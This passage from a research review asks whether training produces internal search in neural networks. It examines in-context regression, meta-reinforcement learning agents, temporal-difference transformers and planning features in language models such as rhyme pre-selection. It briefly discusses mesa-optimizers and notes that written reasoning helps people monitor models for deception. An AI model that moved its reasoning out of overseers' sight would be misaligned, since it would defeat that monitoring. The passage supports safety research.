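The prompt determines which multiplier is best, much as the walls of a maze determine which route is best. In the workshop version of their later study, von Oswald and colleagues say that the network first builds an objective from the prompt and then solves it. But it can build the objective in a rigid way. When they gave regression prompts to the transformers trained on sequences, the predictions improved with more examples but fell short of the best possible fit. These networks had learned to pair each item with the next. If the examples are 1 → 2 and 3 → 6, the prompt reads 1, 2, 3, 6, and the network also treats (2, 3) as an example. The best multiplier for all three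 pairs is about 1.86 instead of 2. Adding specially trained tokens to the prompt reduced the error, so the objective wasn't completely rigid.

Gradient descent also never compares alternatives such as w = 1 and w = 3, because it only revises a single guess. On Vendrov's scale, this is close to a thermostat. It fits the looser pattern in *Searching for Search* better, because each layer leaves an error on every pair and the next layer uses those errors to improve the guess. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimizer requires an explicitly represented objective. The layers store the remaining errors but never add them up into a loss, so whether such a transformer qualifies depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly".

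The regression case is still a good counterexample to the claim that training can build an optimizer only all at once. When the pairs are in place, a weak step helps, a stronger one helps more, and further layers can improve the result.

Search over actions is harder to build this way because its errors provide less guidance. The leftover error in a regression prompt gives the direction and rough size of the next layer's correction. Finding that the eastern corridor is a dead end doesn't show how to change that route into the northern one, and no route lies halfway between them. A network has to get the second route from somewhere else and predict where it leads. The Sokoban network partly avoids this difficulty because it can gradually strengthen and weaken the arrows of several routes, but it does so for only one kind of goal. The regression experiments don't show whether training could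 similarly build up a search that accepts arbitrary goals.

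## Do agents trained on many tasks learn to plan in new ones?

The transformers in the regression experiments were given their examples, but an agent that learns a new task by acting also has to choose which examples to collect. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains agents to do this by giving them a long series of related tasks, such as mazes with the exit in a different place each time.

*RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) introduced very similar versions of this method at about the same time. Both train a recurrent network that receives its last action and the resulting reward as inputs. The network keeps its memory throughout a task and loses it when the next task begins. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over each task. After training, the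 researchers freeze the weights, so any improvement within a new task must come from the network's activations.

An agent could improve from one attempt to the next by learning from experience, for example by repeating an action that earned a reward. It could also improve by searching over imagined actions.

### Keeping score

Suppose a slot machine has two arms. One pays 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. Researchers call this a *two-armed bandit*. Choosing at random earns a reward on 50% of pulls. A crude rule is to repeat an arm if it just paid and switch if it didn't. This picks the better arm 75% of the time and earns a reward on 62.5% of pulls.

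An agent can count each payment from arm A, and each failure to pay from arm B, as a vote for A. If it follows the majority of its recent votes, it performs better as it remembers more of them.

| Recent results counted | Picks the better arm | Pulls that pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 84% | 67% |
| 5 | 90% | 70% |
| 9 | 95% | 73% |

A recurrent network can keep a running total of votes that fades with each pull. If the total loses more than half its value each time, the latest vote always outweighs all the earlier ones combined. An agent that always picked the leading arm would then gain nothing from a slightly longer memory. But these networks output probabilities, so even a faint trace of an older vote helps on average, and training can gradually strengthen that trace.

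The ideal record is a *belief*, the probability of each possible version of the task given the results so far. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) compared networks' internal states with these beliefs on two-armed bandits. Networks with an added prediction module matched the beliefs more closely than ordinary RL² networks did.

Ordinary networks can still perform well. With five arms and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network earned 78.7 on average, compared with 78.3 for the Gittins index, a method with optimality guarantees for problems of this kind. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network earned 439 and the Gittins index 464. The researchers also trained the same kind of network to imitate the index's choices, and it performed as well as the index, so the network could represent a better strategy than the one reinforcement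 learning had found.

### Paying for information

In some tasks, an agent can earn more overall by first giving up some reward to learn something useful. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent had five pulls on a machine with 11 arms. Nine arms gave a reward of 1 and one gave 5. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the amount indicated which arm gave 5, so a reward of 0.2 meant it was the second arm.

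The informative arm gives an average reward of 0.55, while a random choice among the others gives 1.4. But an agent that pulls the informative arm first and then uses the information earns an average of 20.55 over five pulls, compared with 11 for an agent that tries the other arms in turn and stays with the one that gives 5 if it finds it. The trained network learned to pull the informative arm once and then go straight to the best arm.

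A fixed rule is enough to produce this behavior: pull the eleventh arm first, then the arm that its reward indicates. The behavior looks like planning because the agent accepts a loss now for a later gain, but the agent doesn't have to compare the two itself. Training can favor the rule because the gain outweighs the loss, and store it in the weights.

The rule does pose a small coordination problem, because pulling the informative arm wastes a pull until the network can use its message. Pulling it is better than pulling at random once about 15% of the later pulls hit the best arm, up from 10% by chance. To be better than trying the arms in turn, that share has to reach about 40%. Wang and colleagues gave the network a bonus for random choices early in training and gradually removed it. The bonus may have made the network pull the informative arm often enough to learn to use the message before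 those pulls were worthwhile.

### The two-step task

An agent has little reason to look ahead in a bandit task, because its choices don't change its situation. Neuroscientists use the *two-step task* to distinguish *model-free* behaviour, which relies on how much reward actions have brought before, from *model-based* behaviour, which uses predictions of where actions lead.

In Wang and colleagues' version, the agent first chooses between two actions, here called left and right. Left leads to a red room 75% of the time and to a blue room otherwise, while right does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. The better room changes at random between episodes, but the effects of left and right never change.

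Suppose the agent goes left, ends up in the blue room by chance, and gets a reward. A model-free agent tends to go left again, because left has just paid. A model-based agent goes right, because right is the better way to reach the blue room. Simple versions of the two strategies differ whenever the last transition was a rare one:

| Result of going left | Model-free choice | Model-based choice |
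|---|---|---|
| Red room (common), reward | Left | Left |
| Blue room (rare), reward | Left | Right |
| Red room (common), no reward | Right | Right |
| Blue room (rare), no reward | Right | Left |

Wang and colleagues' network showed the model-based pattern, although they trained it with a model-free algorithm. According to *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), Wang and colleagues reported such behaviour again in a 2018 paper and proposed that the prefrontal cortex resembles this kind of system.

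But a network can produce the same pattern without predicting anything when it chooses. It only has to remember which room seems better, then go left if it's the red one and right if it's the blue one. Training can store these two responses in the network's weights because left usually leads to red in every episode. Wang and colleagues suspected that their network worked this way, citing earlier work showing that a model-free system can produce the pattern if it represents its situation suitably.

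Training could reach this rule in small steps, each earning more reward. Random choices are rewarded on 50% of trials. Repeating a first action that was just rewarded, and switching otherwise, raises this to 58%. Choosing based on the last room and its reward raises it to 66%, and always making the better first choice would raise it to 70%. Training can therefore make the agent's behaviour look more model-based without building search.

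Changing where the actions lead makes the task a better test. The version in *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* sometimes reverses the transitions and includes a cue that shows when they are reversed. But a network could handle this with four stored responses instead of two. A stronger test would require the agent to learn the transitions afresh in each episode.

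*Been There, Done That* (2018) gave a similar agent a memory for past episodes and tested it on a two-step task with cues that referred back to those episodes. The researchers fitted models of choice to the agent's behaviour to identify its strategy. These models can show which strategy best describes the agent's choices, but not whether the network looks ahead to make them.

Duan and colleagues' maze experiment also leaves it unclear whether the agent planned. The agent explored new mazes from a first-person view and got two attempts at each. In small mazes, successful attempts took 52 steps on average the first time and 39 the second. The agent must have remembered something from the first attempt, although it occasionally forgot where the target was and explored again. It may have planned a route to the target or repeated turns that had worked.

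### Copying a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained transformers to imitate how a reinforcement learning algorithm learns. They first ran a standard algorithm on many separate tasks and saved everything it did, from its first attempts to its last. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because the actions improve over a history, the transformer has to predict slightly better actions than those it has just seen.

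In one task, the agent has to find an invisible key and then an invisible door in a dark nine-by-nine room. There are 6,561 possible combinations of key and door positions, and the training histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them. With its weights frozen, the transformer improved through trial and error until it was close to optimal on combinations that were mostly new.

To check whether the histories mattered, the researchers trained another transformer on expert play alone. It failed to explore and improve in most settings, probably because experts' records contain few examples of bad play getting better. The transformer trained on histories began to learn when its memory covered about one episode, and it needed a memory of two to four episodes to learn near-optimally.

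The transformer could also learn faster than the algorithm it copied. When Laskin and colleagues kept only every tenth episode of a history, the improvement from one remaining episode to the next was about ten times as large, and the transformer learned to improve in larger steps.

None of this requires search. In a dark room, an agent can explore until it gets a reward and then return to the same place. Like Leela's network, the transformer had a detailed target to imitate, so its success is weak evidence about whether training on rewards alone would produce the same ability.

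Son, Lee and Kim (2025) argue in *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* that such transformers inherit the slow, gradual updates of the algorithms they copy. The researchers therefore also trained the transformer to predict the environment, and had it simulate possible outcomes before acting. The resulting agents needed significantly fewer interactions than comparable agents without planning. The researchers supplied the planning procedure, and its benefit suggests that copying the algorithms had not already given the transformer an equally good one.

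### Values that spread through the layers

Transformers can also learn a well-known reinforcement learning method, *temporal-difference learning*, and run it on the experience in their prompt. The method estimates the value of each state, meaning the future reward to expect from it. After a step from state s to state s′ with reward R, it changes the estimate by

α[R + γV(s′) − V(s)],

where α is the step size and γ discounts later rewards.

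Suppose the prompt records a walk through squares A, B and C to an exit with a reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. Each square's estimated value starts at 0. With a step size of 1, the first update sets C's value to 1, the second sets B's to 0.9, and the third sets A's to 0.81. The values spread back from the reward one square per update, much as distances spread from the exit in the maze example.

Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* that each layer of a linear transformer can carry out one such update. They then trained a three-layer transformer, whose layers shared weights, on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. They trained it only to estimate values accurately, but its weights came to match the hand-built solution closely. The transformer did not learn this method when every task had the same transitions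 or represented states in the same way, so varied tasks seem to matter here, as they did in regression.

The published record of how the weights changed averages 30 runs, so it can't show whether the change was gradual within each run. For a single layer, the researchers proved that once the weights have a certain form, the average training update preserves it. Weights that implement temporal-difference learning have this form, but the researchers didn't prove that training reaches it.

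Such a transformer learns from experience to estimate how good a state is under a fixed way of acting, but it never chooses an action, so it doesn't search. Later theory in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) moves closer to choosing actions, because it covers improving the way of acting as well as evaluating it.

### Inside an agent that takes shortcuts

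Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, looked for planning inside a three-layer transformer. They gave it a record of someone exploring a new environment, followed by the agent's current state, and trained it on the right answers to predict the best action. The environments were either open five-by-five grids or branching mazes. Each used new codes for its states, so the network couldn't recognise them from training.

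In the grids, the network performed almost as well as possible once the record included one visit to the reward. When the record showed only a roundabout route, the network took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, often through squares missing from the record. Random behaviour would have produced one in 2% of tests.

Fang and Rajan blocked a network's access to memories of the states along a route at the moment of choosing, and it could still choose correctly. Planning a route at that moment would require information about those states, so they concluded that the network wasn't planning a path.

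In the grids, the network seems to use its memories to place the states on an internal map, work out the direction of the reward, and move that way. This is the heuristic "turn towards the exit" with a learned map. It explains the shortcuts, and it works well because the grids have no walls.

The branching mazes required a different method. The test maze had 127 states, and in all but a few of them the best action was to go back towards the root. Only the six junctions on the path from the root to the reward required a turn into a left or right branch. Before it receives the current state, the network appears to join remembered steps and mark the memories that lie on this path. To choose an action, it then looks up memories of the current state. If they are marked, it reads off the correct turn. Otherwise, it goes back towards the root.

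Fang and Rajan place this outside the usual categories of model-free and model-based learning. Marking a path back from the reward resembles doing part of the planning in advance. But as in the earlier tree-climbing task, the network has no alternative routes to compare.

Training could plausibly build the method in small steps. The rule "go back towards the root" is right in about 95% of states, although an agent that always followed it would get stuck at the root. Each additional junction the network learns to mark corrects the action in one more state. Fang and Rajan studied a finished network, the best of five they trained, so they don't show whether it developed this way. They also acknowledge that other settings might produce more familiar kinds of planning.

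### Experience or imagined actions?

There is strong evidence that training can produce agents that learn from experience. These agents improve in new tasks while their weights are frozen, and in some cases researchers have identified what the networks store and how they use it. There is much less evidence that the agents search over imagined actions. The main evidence is behaviour that simpler rules can also produce, and Fang and Rajan found such rules inside an agent whose shortcuts looked like planning.

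An agent's choices can also reveal a world model that the agent doesn't use for search. *General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a way to recover predictions about an environment from an agent's policy alone, and links having such a model to how capable the agent is. But the two stored responses in the two-step task reveal which action usually leads to which room, and a network can follow them without comparing possible futures.

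In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, Chen, Callaway and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent network to select computations, which is closer to the control that search needs. They drew on a theory of how to balance the benefit of thinking against the resources it uses. In simple choice tasks, the network approximated the best methods. It remains unclear whether training would extend this ability to long sequences of imagined actions.

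A clearer test of search would use mazes whose walls change in every task. The agent would see each corridor separately, then start where the best route first leads away from the reward. Neither moving towards the reward nor repeating an earlier route would work. Wang and colleagues thought varied tasks might produce more explicit planning, and cited earlier recurrent networks that learned to approximate a planning method on random mazes. The Sokoban network also learned to plan routes through varied layouts, but it could see the whole board. The agent in this test would first have to piece the maze together from memory.

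## Do language models search internally, or do they search in writing?

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can depend on everything it has already written. It could therefore search in writing, by making an attempt, finding a mistake and trying again. It could also search internally, by comparing alternatives in its activations before it produces a token.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

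In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had guessed that it wrote the second line word by word and looked for a rhyme only at the end.

To check, they broke the model's activations down into *features*, internal signals that each respond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, the line ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", the model wrote a different line that ended in "green". They then injected planned words in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

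The planned word also shaped the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a starving rabbit, and suppressing those features changed that part of the line.

This is good evidence of look-ahead, and the model had two candidates available. But the experiments don't show that it predicted how each line would turn out and chose the better one. It may have chosen "rabbit" just because rabbits are associated with carrots. The researchers also found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, because either their tools missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

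### Planning in some tasks and not others

Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google. It continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature passed their test for planning. Signals for the sound of the rhyme and for the idea of compulsion seem to have combined at the last moment to produce "habit".

They also tested the model on 60 short programming problems that its instruction-tuned version, trained to follow requests, could solve. They could classify only 24, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one planning case, the program had to sort pairs by their second element. The model wrote a comma because it was preparing to write a "1" later, to select that element. When the researchers suppressed the signal for "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

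The base model, which hadn't been instruction-tuned, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only seven of the 13 planning ones. It often planned, but sometimes for the wrong token. On one problem, it prepared for both a right and a wrong continuation, and when the researchers suppressed the wrong one, it produced the correct formula. In this case, the model had the candidates before it could reliably choose between them. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning but doesn't create it.

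### Half-built planning in medium-sized models

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) compared five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They distinguish *forward planning*, in which an internal signal causes a later word, from *backward planning*, in which the same signal also shapes the words before that later word. One of their prompts was "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model has to continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next.

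The two smallest models always wrote "a". The largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and the models with 4 and 8 billion weights fell in between. Yet these medium-sized models already had features for the planned word. Multiplying those features by five made the models much more likely to write "an" where they had failed to.

Such a weak plan can lower the training loss before it changes what the model writes. If it raises the probability of "an" from 5% to 10%, the model still writes "a", but its loss when "an" is the correct token falls by 0.69. For search to develop gradually, its half-built stages must be useful, as this one is. But the evidence comes from finished models of different sizes, so it doesn't show that any one model went through this stage during training.

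Longer plans were rare. The larger models often rhymed couplets correctly, and changing their rhyme features could change the final rhyme. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. Hanna and Ameisen also found different mechanisms for articles and for couplets, and describe the models' planning abilities as piecemeal. These findings are closer to the mixture that *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts than to a general-purpose search.

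They suggest that models learn to plan only after using up simpler ways to reduce the loss, because each kind of backward planning needs its own mechanism. Teacher-forcing may also weaken the incentive to plan, because the training text supplies the "an" before "accountant" even when the model fails to prepare for it. A model that learns from its own outputs has to continue from "a" if it wrote that instead, so reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan.

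How common planning appears to be depends partly on the test. *What's the plan?* (2026) changed the activations of open models while they wrote rhymes or answered questions, and reports evidence of planning in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) found that, in three model families, information suitable for planning became easier to read at the line break as models grew. But altering this information changed the output only in models of certain sizes and designs.

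### How many steps fit in one pass?

Choosing a rhyme takes few sequential steps. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps a model can plan before writing anything, using the path-star task. The model must trace one arm of a star-shaped graph back from its end to find the arm's first node. Each training run used arms of a single length and gave feedback only on that first node, so the model had no easier versions to learn from.

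| Model | How it learned the task | Longest arm solved above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with 1.6 million weights | Trained from scratch | 3 steps |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Fine-tuned | 5 steps |
| GPT-5.4, written reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 steps |

Larger models handled many more arms, but only slightly longer ones. The researchers couldn't fine-tune GPT-5.4, so it might be able to learn more than seven steps.

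Fine-tuned models trained directly on arms of six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Yet some models trained on shorter arms could handle arms of up to eight steps. Their weights could therefore represent the longer computation, but training couldn't produce it when only a complete solution earned a reward.

Some methods let a model reason in continuous hidden states. One, Coconut, feeds the model's internal state back in as its next input instead of a written word. This gives the model more sequential steps without any readable text. But Xu and colleagues point out that such methods rely on designers knowing something about the computation in advance, such as where to put the hidden steps or how many to use. The success of these methods therefore doesn't show that ordinary training would produce hidden search on its own.

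### Searching on paper

A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes before its answer. For example, a model asked to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, using each number once, might first write 25 + 3 + 4 = 32, then reject this because it leaves out the 30. It might then work backwards from 32 = 8 × 4, which leaves making 8 from 25, 30 and 3, and finish with 30 − 25 + 3 = 8.

This text contains a candidate, a check and a decision to try something else. Writing also makes it much easier to connect the parts of search. The model can already read a written attempt, which stays available to every later step. Even if an evaluation finishes only in the last layer, the model can write down the result and use it to choose the next token.

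Weak versions of these habits can help too. Suppose an attempt is right 20% of the time, and the model makes a second attempt whenever it thinks the first is wrong. If it catches half of its wrong answers and never rejects a right one, its success rate rises to 28%. If it catches all of them, the rate is 36%. Each improvement in checking therefore raises the success rate. Checking helps here only if the model then makes a second attempt, but the two often appear together in human text, as when someone writes that an approach failed and tries another. Working backwards and setting subgoals can help without checking or a second attempt.

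### The habits a model needs first

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much a model's starting habits affect its improvement under reinforcement learning. They trained two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on the number game Countdown. Both started with low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%.

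Before this training, Qwen already checked its work, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backwards far more often than Llama did. To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on worked examples that showed them. Llama then reached Qwen's level after reinforcement learning, provided the examples had included backtracking.

The examples worked just as well when all their solutions were wrong. Examples with an empty chain of thought, or with meaningless filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30% to 35%. So the benefit came from the habits rather than from correct answers or longer outputs.

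When the examples contained all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Gandhi and colleagues explain that a model needs starting habits because reinforcement learning can amplify only what already appears in successful attempts.

The habits were uncommon even in mathematical web text. When the researchers trained Llama further on mathematical text selected and rewritten to contain more of them, it again improved about as much as Qwen. Similar text without the habits helped little. These experiments cover only two small models and one game, and other tasks may depend on other habits. But they are unusually direct evidence that whether training can improve a model's search depends on which parts of search the model already has.

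### New strategies or better odds?

If reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model already does, it may never produce a new strategy. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Reinforcement-trained models solved more problems than their base models when each had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had many attempts.

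For example, suppose a base model solves one problem on 10% of attempts and another on 2%. Training raises the first to 80% and lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 40%. But with 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model can solve only the first.

The same pattern appeared in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models also assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions, which suggests they could already have produced them. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's written reasoning expanded the set of problems it could solve.

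One reply is that a base model may reach a right answer by bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a mathematical solution only if its reasoning was also correct, and concluded that flawed solutions were much of the reason the base model appeared to catch up. But Yue and colleagues had checked base models' solutions to some of the hardest problems by hand, and found valid reasoning for most of those problems. Lucky guesses are also an unlikely explanation in programming, where an answer has to pass a set of tests.

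Another reply is that better steps can add up to a new strategy. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning builds solutions the base model lacked by improving its performance on subtasks it could already solve. As with the 20-step plans discussed earlier, better accuracy on each step can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. Whether that counts as a new strategy or better odds is partly a matter of definition.

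*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) describes evidence that models can learn to combine skills from their earlier training, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a suitable curriculum can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and suggest that better exploration or longer interaction with an environment might change it.

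### A substitute for internal search, or a source of it?

Learning to search in writing could remove a model's incentive to learn to search internally. Once a model can solve a problem in writing, solving it silently earns little extra reward. Existing heuristics reduce the incentive for internal search in much the same way. Xu and colleagues found that models trained to write out each backward step solved path-star graphs with 20 steps after only 20 training updates, while training on answers alone had failed at six steps. They argue that if this holds more widely, models may have to write down complex reasoning, which would help people monitor it for signs of deception.

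This shows that models can search much more easily in writing than internally, but it doesn't show that searching in writing stops internal search from developing. To test that, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without written reasoning, then compare how far ahead each can plan without writing.

Written search could also supply examples that training compresses into the weights, and some direct evidence supports this. Xu and colleagues taught a small transformer to write out its backward steps, then used a method that gradually moves written reasoning inside the network. On graphs with two arms, it learned to plan six steps without writing them, compared with three when it trained on answers alone. Removing the written steps gradually can let the network learn through several smaller changes instead of one large coordinated change, because the remaining text supplies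 the steps it can't yet do internally.

A milder change happened in Gandhi and colleagues' experiment without anyone removing text. Early in training, Qwen wrote out its checks, such as that a result was too high. Later, it listed one attempt after another until it reached the target. The checking may have moved into the network, but Qwen still wrote out its attempts, and recognising that a number matches the target takes very little computation.

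The evidence therefore suggests that internal search may develop from written search, but only for a simple task and with a training method designed to produce that result. Even then, the compression did not fully carry over to more complex graphs.
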